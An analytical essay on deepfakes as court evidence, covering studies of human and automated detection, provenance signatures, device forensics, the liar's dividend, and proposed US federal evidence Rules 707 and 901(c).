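Judge Kolakowski recognised the fake witness in *Mendones* by watching and listening, with a genuine video of the same woman for comparison. Newer fakes are much harder to spot. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 clips of people speaking in public, and matched them with 271 real ones. They tested about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, on muted five-second clips, half of them fake. The volunteers recognised 76.0% of the real clips and 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from two earlier collections.

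The volunteers did better than chance overall. They caught 52.6% of the fake clips, which Shykula and colleagues describe as near chance, but they called only 24% of the real clips fake, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Averaged over real and fake clips, they were right about 64% of the time. The results for individual generators are more worrying. The volunteers caught 76.5% of the fakes from Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3, an open-source model, made from a still image of a real person. Since they called real clips fake at almost the same rate, they apparently could not tell these LTX clips from real ones. A litigant faking a video of an opponent would probably also start from a photograph.

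A judge can watch a longer clip with the sound on, pause it, and ask whether it fits the rest of the case, but earlier research also gives little reason to trust the naked eye. A 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers, cited by Shykula and colleagues, put human accuracy near chance. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of fake face photographs and reaches much the same conclusion about untrained people and high-quality fakes. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people classified both faces and voices significantly better than chance. These findings are compatible, because people can beat chance and still make far too many mistakes for a court to rely on their judgement.

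Voices matter especially because a witness can authenticate one so easily. In the roof case, the homeowner may identify the adjuster's voice after speaking to him twice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners judged a clone and the real voice to belong to the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised AI-generated voices as artificial only about 60% of the time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that people may do better with the voices of partners and friends, but often make mistakes with voices they know only slightly. A wife's testimony about her husband's voice is therefore probably more reliable than the homeowner's about the adjuster's, but Rule 901 accepts both.

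Familiarity seems to help with video too. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), a small sample of 24 people judged whether a speaker was the person named, and were right 80.8% of the time overall and 73.3% on fakes. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people also did better than chance on videos of well-known figures, but they did worse on the fakes than on the real videos and felt just as confident about both. So a witness may be certain that a video is genuine and still be wrong.

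### What a fake does to jurors, and what a warning does

No published experiment seems to have tested how a deepfake changes mock jurors' verdicts. In the closest work, ordinary adults judged whether somebody was guilty. In the second of three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), Americans watched a one-minute video of a fictional local official admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some saw an actor's real performance, and others saw a version with a different face swapped in. Beforehand, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read that this particular video was a deepfake.

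| Warning before the video | Judged him guilty because of the real video | Judged him guilty because of the deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 86.5% |
| "Deepfakes exist" | 82.1% | 62.5% |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 65.8% | 47.1% |

Each group had between 34 and 40 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But in a control group of 48, who heard slot-machine noise over the admission, only 10.4% judged him guilty because of the video. Disbelief in the warning does not fully explain the results, since 21 of the 47 people who had read either warning and agreed that the deepfake was fake still relied on it to find him guilty.

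Some of them may have treated the deepfake as part of the story. The official was fictional and they had almost no other information, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that the framing of the task may explain some of the effect. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave people more information in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. In each of two experiments, 1,250 British adults read a briefing about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman who claimed to have seen a politician driving the car. A warning made people less sure of his guilt, but they still rated him guiltier than people who had read only the briefing. In the second experiment, some people also heard that the supposed witness had fraud convictions. Even together, the warning and the convictions removed only about half of the video's effect.

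Jurors hear cross-examination, receive instructions and argue with each other, so they may do better than people answering a questionnaire alone. Still, these results suggest that keeping a fake from the jury is safer than showing it with a warning. Under the present authentication rule, a judge who thinks a recording is probably fake must often let the jury see or hear it with a warning.

In the bribery experiment, a general warning also lowered the average rating of guilt among people who saw the real video, from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from -3 to 3, although they were no more likely to say that the video was fake. A judge who routinely warned juries about deepfakes might therefore weaken the effect of genuine recordings. CU Boulder describes a report that calls for training to help judges and jurors evaluate AI-made or AI-enhanced footage. Its designers should check that the training improves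 accuracy and doesn't just make people suspicious. *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, reports that people who were told how well they had done at spotting deepfakes got no better at it but became more inclined to call later videos fake.

### How automated detectors work

Most detectors are programs trained on thousands of examples labelled real or fake. Some examine single frames for odd textures or the edges of a pasted face, while others compare successive frames for unnatural movement. The program gives each file a score, and the user sets the threshold above which it flags a file as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files.

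Researchers often report AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine file. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, while random guessing gives 50%.

Detectors can catch fakes that people miss. Three detectors reached AUCs of 79.5% to 83.8% on the LTX clips that the volunteers couldn't distinguish from real ones. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) reports that people generally perform considerably worse than specialised detectors. But a detector learns the traces that particular generators leave, and a new generator may not leave them. Shykula and colleagues tested nine academic detectors trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. Their AUCs ranged from 75.6% to 94.3% on a 2025 collection of face swaps and animated faces, but only from 44.0% to 69.7% on the new clips. An AUC below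 50% means that the detector tended to score real clips as more suspicious than fakes. A video generated from scratch lacks the seam that a face swap may leave around the face.

Retraining a detector on newer fakes can help, but unpredictably. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one open-source generator, its AUC rose from 76.6% to 95.6% on Google's Veo 3.1 but fell from 71.0% to 69.9% on Kling 3.0. Retraining it on a different generator's clips lowered its average AUC across all the generators. Forensic examiners seldom know which program made a disputed video, so they usually can't tell whether retraining has made the detector better or worse at judging it.

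A detector can also score well by measuring compression instead of signs of fakery, if the real pictures in its training set are heavily compressed and the fakes are not. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress in the field to such shortcuts. These shortcuts fail on files from outside the laboratory. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that, in a test on deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024, open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC (a measure of how well they separate real from fake), and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

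Court exhibits have often passed through a messaging app or an editing program, which discards fine detail, including some traces of forgery. *Celeb-DF++* (2025) found that strong compression cut detectors' performance on whole videos by an average of 7.5%. That loss is modest, but many detectors already struggle with unfamiliar fakes. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) tested detectors under realistic conditions using more than 500,000 high-quality fake images, and fewer than half of the detectors exceeded an AUC of 60%. Simple compression or image enhancement could make them considerably worse.

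Voice detectors can also miss fakes. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* describes a small test of a commercial detector on clones recorded through a microphone or WhatsApp. When a clone spoke different words from the genuine recording, as it usually would in a real case, the detector rated the likelihood of a fake at 83% or more in 13 of 15 tests, but at only 12% and 19% in the other two. It correctly passed all four genuine recordings, but four is far too few to establish how often it would label a genuine recording as fake.

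Genuine footage can contain AI traces too, because people increasingly use AI to sharpen or brighten recordings. If a shopkeeper uses AI to brighten a dark security video before handing it to the police, a detector may correctly find AI processing in a video of something that really happened. The court would still have to work out whether the brightening changed anything that mattered.

### Why most flagged exhibits could be genuine

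Suppose that one exhibit in 200 is fake, and that a detector catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of genuine exhibits. Among 20,000 exhibits, 100 are fake and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 995 of the 19,900 genuine ones. Only 90 of the 1,085 flagged exhibits, or about 8%, are fake.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real share of fakes. The result depends heavily on how suspicious the exhibit was before testing. The table shows this for the same detector and for a person as accurate as the average volunteer in the tests by Shykula and colleagues.

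| Chance of a fake before the test | After the detector flags it | After the person calls it fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 8% | 1% |
| 1 in 20 | 49% | 10% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 69% |

Courts should therefore not run every exhibit through a detector and treat the flagged ones as fake. An expert would have to clear 995 genuine exhibits to confirm 90 fakes, and the parties who offered the genuine ones would have to pay to defend them. A detector is more useful when there is already a specific reason for doubt, such as a missing original or a witness who denies being there. Even then, it can flag a genuine exhibit or pass a fake one. If an exhibit had a 50% chance of being fake before the test and the detector passes it, there is still almost a 10% chance that it is fake.

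A party who wants a jury to hear a detector's result through an expert must satisfy Rule 702, including its requirement that the method be reliable for the case at hand. The maker's advertised accuracy is not enough. The judge needs to know how often the tool errs on files of the same kind, with similar compression, from generators it wasn't trained on. The judge should also be wary when an expert reports that three detectors agree, since detectors trained on the same examples are likely to make the same mistakes. *Deepfakes in Court* (2025) concludes that there is no foolproof way to classify media as authentic or AI-generated, and adds that detection tools can be biased. A tool that wrongly flags one group's recordings more often than others' would unfairly burden that group with proving its recordings are genuine.

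### Signed records of where a file came from

A court can look for proof of where a file came from instead of searching it for signs of forgery. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a technical standard for this. When a camera that supports the standard takes a photograph, it computes a hash (a short code derived from the file's contents) and signs it with a secret digital key, along with details such as the time and the device. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature. If somebody later alters a pixel, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed entry listing the changes.

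A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the scene was real. Someone could point a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake, or film two actors. A thief who extracted a camera's key could sign anything. The record is also unreliable if the device's clock is wrong or the company that vouches for the key can't be trusted.

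The record is easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file with no history, and many apps shrink pictures and remove the attached data when people send or post them. Many older phones never create a record. Some AI generators sign their output as AI-made. That label is strong evidence against a file that still has it, but a forger can remove the label by taking a screenshot.

This is why a missing record proves nothing at present. Suppose that one photograph in 200 is fake, that 2% of the genuine ones reach court with a valid record, and that none of the fakes do. A photograph without a record then has a 0.51% chance of being fake, compared with 0.50% for photographs in general. Even if 95% of genuine photographs had records, the chance would be only about 9%. But a judge used to signed files might begin to distrust unsigned ones, which would disadvantage people with old phones. Starling Lab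 (2026) also lists C2PA and worsening disparities among its remaining concerns about deepfakes in court.

### Examining devices, and who can pay for it

Long before C2PA, courts relied on other methods, including the chain of custody, a record of who has held an item since its creation and what they did with it. Police evidence systems routinely keep such records. But the homeowner has only her own account of what happened to the recording on her phone, and her honesty is in question.

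An examiner can test that account if she hands over the phone. He copies its storage without changing it, finds the original recording and checks whether the phone's logs show the recording app running at that time. He may also find an older version of the recording or traces of an editing program. He usually learns much more this way than by examining the video alone, because a forger has to falsify many records consistently as well as the picture. But the phone may be lost or replaced, and its contents are private, so the other side may need a court order to have it examined.

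Checking a recording against other evidence requires less equipment. If the adjuster admitted on a call that hail wrecked the roof, the phone company should have a record of the call, and his notes for that day may mention it. Doolin, who was charged over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, argued that anyone could fake a video. Ferraro and Gurney report that prosecutors responded by pointing to distinctive details that matched footage from Capitol surveillance cameras and police body cameras. A forger could hardly have altered all of those recordings.

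The side with more records benefits most from corroboration, and the side with more money can more easily have a device examined. An examiner who needs 12 hours at $350 an hour would charge $4,200, which is under 5% of the homeowner's $90,000 claim but more than twice a $2,000 rental deposit. In American civil cases, each side normally pays its own experts. A federal judge can appoint an expert under Rule 706 and divide the fee between the parties, but this helps little if neither can afford it. Defendants in federal criminal cases who cannot pay for an expert can ask the court for the money. A tenant confronted with a forged lease usually has no such right, and a woman seeking a protective order may have her hearing before any examiner could finish.

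For most of these people, the realistic protection is a judge who asks to see the message on the phone itself, rather than a printout, and questions both parties about the circumstances. According to Heaton and colleagues, the National Center for State Courts has published bench cards to help judges assess evidence that may be AI-generated. The cards cost a court almost nothing, but they can't make up for records that no longer exist.

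### The liar's dividend

A different danger is that a dishonest person can dismiss a real recording as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron argued in a 2018 paper that this becomes easier as people learn how simple recordings are to fake. They called this advantage the liar's dividend, as Michigan Public (2023) explains. It can exist without any convincing deepfakes as long as the public has heard of them, so efforts to warn people about deepfakes could make it larger.

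*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a real scandal misinformation. Its five survey experiments asked more than 15,000 Americans about politicians caught saying something embarrassing. Among people who read about the scandal, the false claim cut opposition to the politician by 10 to 12 percentage points, to between 32% and 34%, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*. The claim made no significant difference among those who watched a video of it. That was encouraging for courts, since a video seemed hard to dismiss as fake.

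Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, challenge that conclusion. They point out that many people found half of the videos in the earlier experiments somewhat familiar, which may have made them harder to deny. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two obscure American politicians slurring their words. Some participants then read a statement from the politician claiming the video was a deepfake, and the others read an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. People who read the lie were also more inclined to think somebody had manipulated the video.

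This shows that lying can work better than confessing, but not that it works better than saying nothing, because no group saw the politician stay silent. An apology admits the drunkenness, so it probably lowered the scores of the politicians who gave one. A litigant can make the other side prove its case, so falsely calling a recording a deepfake helps only if it works better than that. In the bribery experiment, which offers a more direct comparison, a specific warning cut the share of participants who found the official guilty on the basis of the real video from 89.7% to 65.8%. In a later experiment with a different confession, the share fell only from 83.3% to 78.9%. The warning seemed to come from a neutral source in both experiments, and jurors may be less willing to believe a defendant with an obvious reason to lie.

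Judges have mostly been unimpressed when lawyers suggest that a recording might be a deepfake. In *Huang v. Tesla*, a family suing over a fatal crash wanted to use recordings of Elon Musk praising the company's Autopilot system. Tesla's lawyers said they could not confirm that the recordings were genuine, because Musk is a common target of deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker wrote in a tentative order that accepting this argument would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake". She also rejected Tesla's proposal that Musk answer questions in writing, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety could be deepfakes* (2023). Tesla's argument therefore made it more likely that Musk would have to answer questions about the recordings in person.

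Guy Reffitt, another January 6 defendant, got further with a deepfake claim that had less support. Mitchell reports in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that prosecutors introduced a video through an FBI agent and the defence did not object. The judge still let Reffitt's lawyer suggest to the jury that the video might be a deepfake, although the lawyer had no basis for saying so. The jury convicted Reffitt. Jenkins and colleagues count his case and Tesla's as examples of the liar's dividend failing, and Starling Lab also finds that courts have rejected unsupported claims of this kind.

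An objection to genuine footage did succeed in the Wisconsin trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, though the defence did not claim the footage was a deepfake. The prosecutor wanted to use pinch-to-zoom to enlarge a video on an iPad. The defence objected that Apple's zoom function uses AI to alter the picture, and did not need evidence to support the objection. According to Mitchell, the judge required the prosecution to call an expert to show that zooming would not change the footage. The prosecution had no expert ready, so it could not zoom in.

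So attempts to exploit the liar's dividend have mostly failed in reported rulings on recordings. But rulings cannot show whether a baseless suggestion of fakery made a juror hesitate in another trial. The only direct evidence from a jury room is limited, and comes from a mock trial about an airstrike in Yemen that Jenkins and colleagues' research project held in September 2023, using a genuine video. The jurors generally accepted the video because they trusted the expert who had examined it, and deepfakes were not central to their discussion. They worried more that the person who had filmed it wasn't there to testify. Mock jurors today would have seen many more deepfakes, and a trial over a rental deposit would have no expert.

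Judges may also be less strict than they expect to be. In the Federal Judicial Center's survey, fewer than half of the judges who had handled a deepfake challenge had demanded a reason first. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from the same survey that a bare claim of "deepfake" would fail in most federal courtrooms, but that conclusion is based on what judges said they would do. If a judge lets a baseless challenge proceed, the tenant with a genuine recording may have to find $4,200 for an examiner or give up a $2,000 deposit.

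## What would the proposed evidence rules change?

The federal evidence rules give judges little guidance on when a deepfake challenge deserves a hearing, and they leave a gap for AI output that no expert has vouched for. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the judges and lawyers who draft changes to those rules, has worked on both problems since 2023. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), treats them separately in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that a party openly presents as the product of AI, such as a program's reading of a medical scan, and would test whether the program is reliable. Draft Rule 901(c) covers a recording or document that one party presents as genuine and another calls an AI fake. Neither was in force by late October 2026.

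Even some people who write to the committee confuse the two. Melissa Sims, a nurse who says the police arrested her because of a deepfake, asked the committee to make Rule 707 stricter. But Rule 707 would not apply to a deepfake, because the person using it passes it off as real. The evidence rules also don't govern whom the police arrest.

### Machine output without an expert

Suppose a doctor looks at a chest scan and sees nothing wrong. Eighteen months later the patient, who is 34 and has never smoked, learns she has lung cancer and sues for malpractice. Her lawyer runs the old scan through an AI program, which marks a spot on the left lung and rates it 94% likely to be cancer.

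If a radiologist testifies and relies on the program, Rule 702 applies, and the judge must consider whether the program is reliable. Courts already do this. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), a federal judge in Delaware rejected an expert's damages calculation partly because the expert could not explain how a software tool had scored the patents.

The lawyer might instead call the technician who loaded the scan and printed the result. The technician gives no expert opinion, so Rule 702 does not clearly apply. Under the authentication rule, the lawyer needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the program "produces an accurate result". A written certificate can sometimes replace the technician's testimony. The court could therefore apply an easier test to the printout than to a radiologist who said the same thing.

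The committee wrote Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025 would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702(a)–(d) if a witness giving the same opinion would have to. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", such as a thermometer or an electronic scale.

The patient's lawyer would have to persuade the judge that the printout more likely than not meets each of the four requirements:

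- **It will help the jury.** The jury has to decide whether a competent doctor would have noticed the spot. A program may detect things that no doctor could see, so even a correct reading may reveal little about negligence.
- **It rests on sufficient facts or data.** The program needs the full set of images at their original quality, and not a few screenshots.
- **It comes from reliable methods.** The lawyer would need tests that show how often the program misses cancers and how often it flags harmless spots.
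- **It applies those methods reliably to the case.** If the maker tested the program only on smokers over 55, its error rates may not hold for a non-smoker of 34.

The last requirement matters because a program can score well for a bad reason. Daniel Capra, the law professor who prepares drafts for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules as its reporter, gives an example in a memorandum to the committee. A system learned to tell huskies from wolves by looking for snow, because most of the husky pictures had snow in the background. A scan program could make the same kind of mistake if most of the cancer scans in its training data came from one hospital's machine.

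Malpractice plaintiffs usually call a doctor anyway, because they normally need one to prove what competent care required. Jeannine Kenney, a lawyer who opposed the rule, told the committee that nobody would offer this kind of evidence without an expert. She is probably right about malpractice, but less likely to be right about criminal cases. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported that prosecutors often present the results of investigative tools through police officers who know how to operate the tools but not how they work. Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who first suggested the rule, gave the example of software that analyses the contents of a suspect's phone. Copying the phone's messages may not require an expert. But if the software also identifies the suspect's key contacts, a judge today could admit that conclusion through an ordinary witness.

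### AI-enhanced video in *Puloka*

*Washington v. Puloka* (2024) shows that examining the software can lead a judge to exclude evidence. The defence in a murder case wanted to show the jury a phone video that it had enhanced with AI. Washington State courts apply the *Frye* test, which asks whether experts in the field generally accept a method. The judge found no evidence that experts accepted the enhancement method and excluded the video (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025).

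The same papers pair *Puloka* with *Weber*, a New York case from the same year. An expert had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to check his calculation of damages, but could not remember what he had asked it. The judge tried Copilot himself, got a different figure each time, and found no evidence that it was reliable.

Rule 707 would not have applied to either case, even in a federal court, because both involved an expert. It would have mattered if the defence in *Puloka* had shown the enhanced video through the person who filmed it. A federal judge would then have had to ask what the software had added. Enhancement programs can fill in detail that the camera never recorded, and the result may look as real as the original.

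### Is Rule 707 needed?

The committee received 59 written comments on Rule 707. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The committee's agenda mentions more than 70 comments, perhaps because it counts the 15 on another rule published at the same time. Five witnesses spoke at a January 2026 hearing, and several had concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026).

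The Justice Department thinks the rule is premature and would prefer not to have it. It sees only "a handful of anecdotal cases" and believes judges can already demand an expert when they need one. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association also wanted to wait to see what problems arise. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders already encounter such evidence in their cases. Both the department and the defenders have a stake in the rule, since prosecutors use many of these tools and defenders have to challenge the results.

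Recent cases support both sides. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman whose mail had gone missing put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to herself. The tracker led to the defendant's home. She could not explain how an AirTag works, but she had tested one by mailing it to her brother. A federal appeals court held that this was enough. Capra considers the case a perfect example of the gap, because one successful test would hardly satisfy Rule 702.

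In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted. The defence's experts said AI had probably helped create the spreadsheets. The prosecutors had only a general certificate, and the judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without better proof of their origin and accuracy. So a judge can be strict under the present rules. Capra replies that the judge may have been wrong to treat a question of reliability as one of authenticity, and that another judge could easily admit the same spreadsheets.

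His answer is persuasive on the law, but neither these cases nor the comments can show how often the gap leads to a wrong verdict.

### What counts as AI?

Many opponents thought "machine-generated evidence" could mean almost anything, including emails. Jeffrey Marion, who represents plaintiffs, worried that it would cover dashcam videos and fetal heart monitors. Capra replied that the rule covered only output that would be expert testimony if a person gave it, and that a dashcam merely records what happens. He was right about the text, but so many lawyers misread it that judges might have too.

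In May 2026 the committee settled on a revised draft that replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for simple instruments. Its definition of artificial intelligence comes from a 2020 statute and covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for goals that people set. The draft also excludes facts that a judge can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them, such as a distance from Google Maps.

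An AirTag may not count as AI under that definition, so the revised rule might not apply to *Gafford*, the committee's own example. The Justice Department also objected that it uses a different definition. The New York City Bar Association made a better proposal to limit the rule to "machine-generated inferential evidence". This would separate machines that measure something from machines that infer something, and the inferences are what need an expert's scrutiny. Judges would also not have to decide whether a program counts as AI. Some cases would still be borderline, since a tracking device partly infers its location.

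### Too lenient, or too expensive?

Some critics feared that Rule 707 would let in more unreliable evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argued that the text would encourage such evidence (*WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI*, 2026). In its comment, the group said that computer output offered without an expert should have to meet a higher standard than Rule 702, because that rule assumes a human witness whom the other side can cross-examine. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which also opposed the published text, wanted a presumption that such output needs an expert. The ACLU supported the rule but wanted an expert in every case.

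Capra replied mainly that today's standard is even lower. He also thought it would make no sense to apply one test to a program when an expert relies on it and a different test to the same program when no expert does.

The committee's revised draft partly addresses these criticisms. It lists the four requirements in Rule 707 instead of referring to Rule 702. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate. Testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) in January had urged the committee to write standards designed for machines, but the revised requirements still closely follow Rule 702.

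Although the rule is for evidence presented without an expert witness, it would usually require an expert. That expert would have to satisfy only the judge, perhaps in a written statement, so the jury could see the patient's printout without hearing from the expert. In its explanatory note, the committee suggests telling jurors that machines make mistakes. That may not be enough, since warnings did little to cancel the effect of deepfakes in experiments. The committee also considered requiring the expert to testify at trial, where the doctor's lawyers could cross-examine them. Members preferred the more flexible version because good tests may one day make an expert unnecessary.

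Other critics worried about cost. Several plaintiffs' lawyers said the rule would make lawsuits more expensive, and one thought the added expense would violate the constitutional right to a jury. The Justice Department feared that a party might need two experts, one to defend the program and another to interpret its results. Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman replied that most disputes would not need a special hearing. Judges could order early disclosure and decide challenges before trial.

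Secrecy may be harder to deal with. A witness at the second hearing asked the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) whether OpenAI would have to hand over its source code and training material if a party offered ChatGPT's output. The draft leaves this to the judge, and the note tells judges to consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators have had access to the system, for example through a research licence. A company that refused all outside testing could therefore make its customers' evidence harder to admit, but it might still choose to protect its secrets.

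The Justice Department also predicted that parties would pick their cases strategically, because a ruling on one program could affect every later case that uses it. The risk is real if the opponent in the first case can't afford an expert. But an earlier ruling could also save money, because a later court could start from a thorough examination of the same program.

### A disputed voicemail under draft Rule 901(c)

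Draft Rule 901(c) raises the standard for proving that a recording is genuine, but only after the opponent has offered some evidence that AI produced it. Suppose the homeowner in the roof case has a voicemail of the insurer's adjuster admitting that hail caused the damage, and the insurer claims she cloned his voice.

Under today's rule, the jury will normally hear the message if she testifies that she knows the adjuster's voice, even if he denies leaving it and phone records support him. Capra described a recent case in the Eastern District of Virginia in which a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge.

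Under the draft, the insurer would need evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication" before the judge looked into its claim. A general statement that voice cloning is easy would not be enough. But if the adjuster swears that he never left the message and the phone company has no record of the call, a reasonable juror could find the voicemail fake. The homeowner would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not genuine, so the judge would exclude it if she thought the chances were even.

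| What the judge has | Today | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| The homeowner recognises the voice, and the insurer only says "deepfake" | Jury hears it | Jury hears it |
| The adjuster also denies the call under oath, and the phone company has no record of it | Jury hears it | Judge probably excludes it |
| An examiner then finds the original message on her phone, with an internet call to match | Jury hears it | Jury hears it if the judge is persuaded |

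If the judge admits the voicemail, the insurer may still tell the jury that it is fake. Furman compared this with a confession that a defendant says the police coerced. The judge decides whether the jury may hear the confession, and the defendant can then argue to the jury that it is worthless.

Having judges screen disputed recordings would also keep some genuine ones from juries. Suppose that opponents offer enough evidence of fakery against 100 recordings, of which 70 are genuine, and that judges classify 80% of both the genuine and the fake ones correctly. Today juries would normally hear all 100. Under the draft they would hear 56 genuine recordings and 6 fakes, while judges would exclude 14 genuine recordings and 24 fakes. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often jurors would have recognised the 24 fakes and how much the 14 parties needed their genuine recordings. The experiments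 with deepfake videos suggest that jurors would find many fakes hard to disregard, which supports the draft, but nobody has measured how accurately judges would classify the recordings.

### Who can afford each step?

Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how a challenger could offer evidence of fakery if good deepfakes are undetectable. Capra acknowledged the difficulty but suggested that a challenger could use clues other than the recording itself, such as the device it came from or the genuine files stored with it. A challenger who cannot pay for an expert may therefore still have evidence to offer, but the judge would have to accept such clues as sufficient.

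Furman thought the first step might be fairly easy because a defendant could swear that he is not the person in the video. Capra answered that the judge would still have to find this sufficient, and that a bare claim would not be enough. But a judge applying this low standard is not allowed to decide whether the witness is telling the truth. If a reasonable juror could believe the adjuster's sworn denial, that denial should be enough by itself. The adjuster would risk prosecution for perjury, but making the statement would take him almost no money or effort.

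So the draft could help a poor person who challenges a recording but hurt one who offers a genuine recording. Suppose a tenant in a $2,000 deposit dispute wants to use a voicemail from her landlord as evidence. Today her own testimony would usually be enough to get it admitted. Under the draft, if the landlord denies under oath that he left it, she might have to pay an examiner $4,200 or do without the voicemail as evidence.

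A small change to the explanatory note would make this worse. Under the December 2025 version, which Furman (2025) sent to the committee's parent body in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, testimony from a witness with knowledge would not "necessarily" meet the higher standard. The May 2026 version replaces "necessarily" with "ordinarily". The committee's reason was that a witness can sincerely mistake a fake for the real thing. But the rule's text does not require an expert. The note could add that the original message on the tenant's phone, together with a matching call record, may be enough. That would protect her without admitting every recording whose owner recognises the voice.

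### When must a challenger speak up?

Under the draft, a party who plans to argue that an item is an AI fake would have to give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court orders otherwise. This would give the homeowner time to collect records or hire an examiner, and spare the jury a long argument during trial. The committee decided not to require written notice, so raising the problem at a pretrial conference could be enough.

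The Justice Department doubted that this would work in criminal cases. Judges are reluctant to make defendants reveal their plans, so they might often excuse a late challenge. Prosecutors would then have to find an expert while the jury waited. Another committee member imagined the defence playing a fake video of a government witness that the prosecutors had never seen. The notice clause would not prevent that, because it binds only the party who challenges an item. But once the prosecutors offered some evidence of fakery, the defence would have to meet the higher standard.

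Notice also does not stop a lawyer from hinting to jurors that no recording deserves their trust. The committee thinks judges can already prevent this. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easily a text message can be faked, because he had nothing to connect the demonstration to his own case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge overturned a judgment for the defence after a defence lawyer called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without any basis. But these powers help only when judges use them, and the lawyer in the *Reffitt* trial was allowed to make a similarly baseless suggestion.

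### Why only generative AI?

The draft covers only fakes made with generative AI. If the homeowner had hired an impressionist to imitate the adjuster, or spliced together two real messages by hand, today's low standard would still apply. The insurer may know the voicemail is false without knowing how the homeowner made it.

Furman asked whether the rule should cover all fakes, which would also remove the need to define generative AI. Capra was reluctant, arguing that other fakes are easier to detect and that a broader rule would unsettle the law on matters such as social media posts. His distinction makes sense for video, where a convincing fake once took skill and money. It works badly for text messages and documents, because a forged screenshot looks the same whether its maker used a chatbot or an image editor. A rule for all disputed recordings, however they were made, would be simpler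 to apply and would leave the law on documents alone, but it would not address forged letters and invoices.

The Justice Department is collecting information on documents and has prepared a survey of administrative law judges, who decide claims for government benefits, often from people without lawyers. The survey asks what the judges need to handle potentially fabricated evidence and whether it matters to them how the evidence was made. The department hoped for results in September 2026.

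### Rival proposals

Two professors suggested a smaller change. The present rule lists ways to authenticate an item, such as testimony from a witness who recognises a voice, and any one of them is enough. Under their proposal, a judge "may" accept such proof, so the judge could exclude a suspicious voicemail even though the homeowner recognises the voice. The committee rejected this because it gave judges discretion without a standard, so two judges might treat the same voicemail differently.

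Grimm and Grossman have proposed a different second step. Once a challenger has shown enough reason to suspect a fake, the judge would admit the item only if its value as evidence outweighed the harm it could do to the challenger. This would let the judge consider how damaging a false recording would be. But a recording's value depends mostly on whether it is genuine, so the judge would still have to assess that. Under the committee's draft, the judge would address that question directly.

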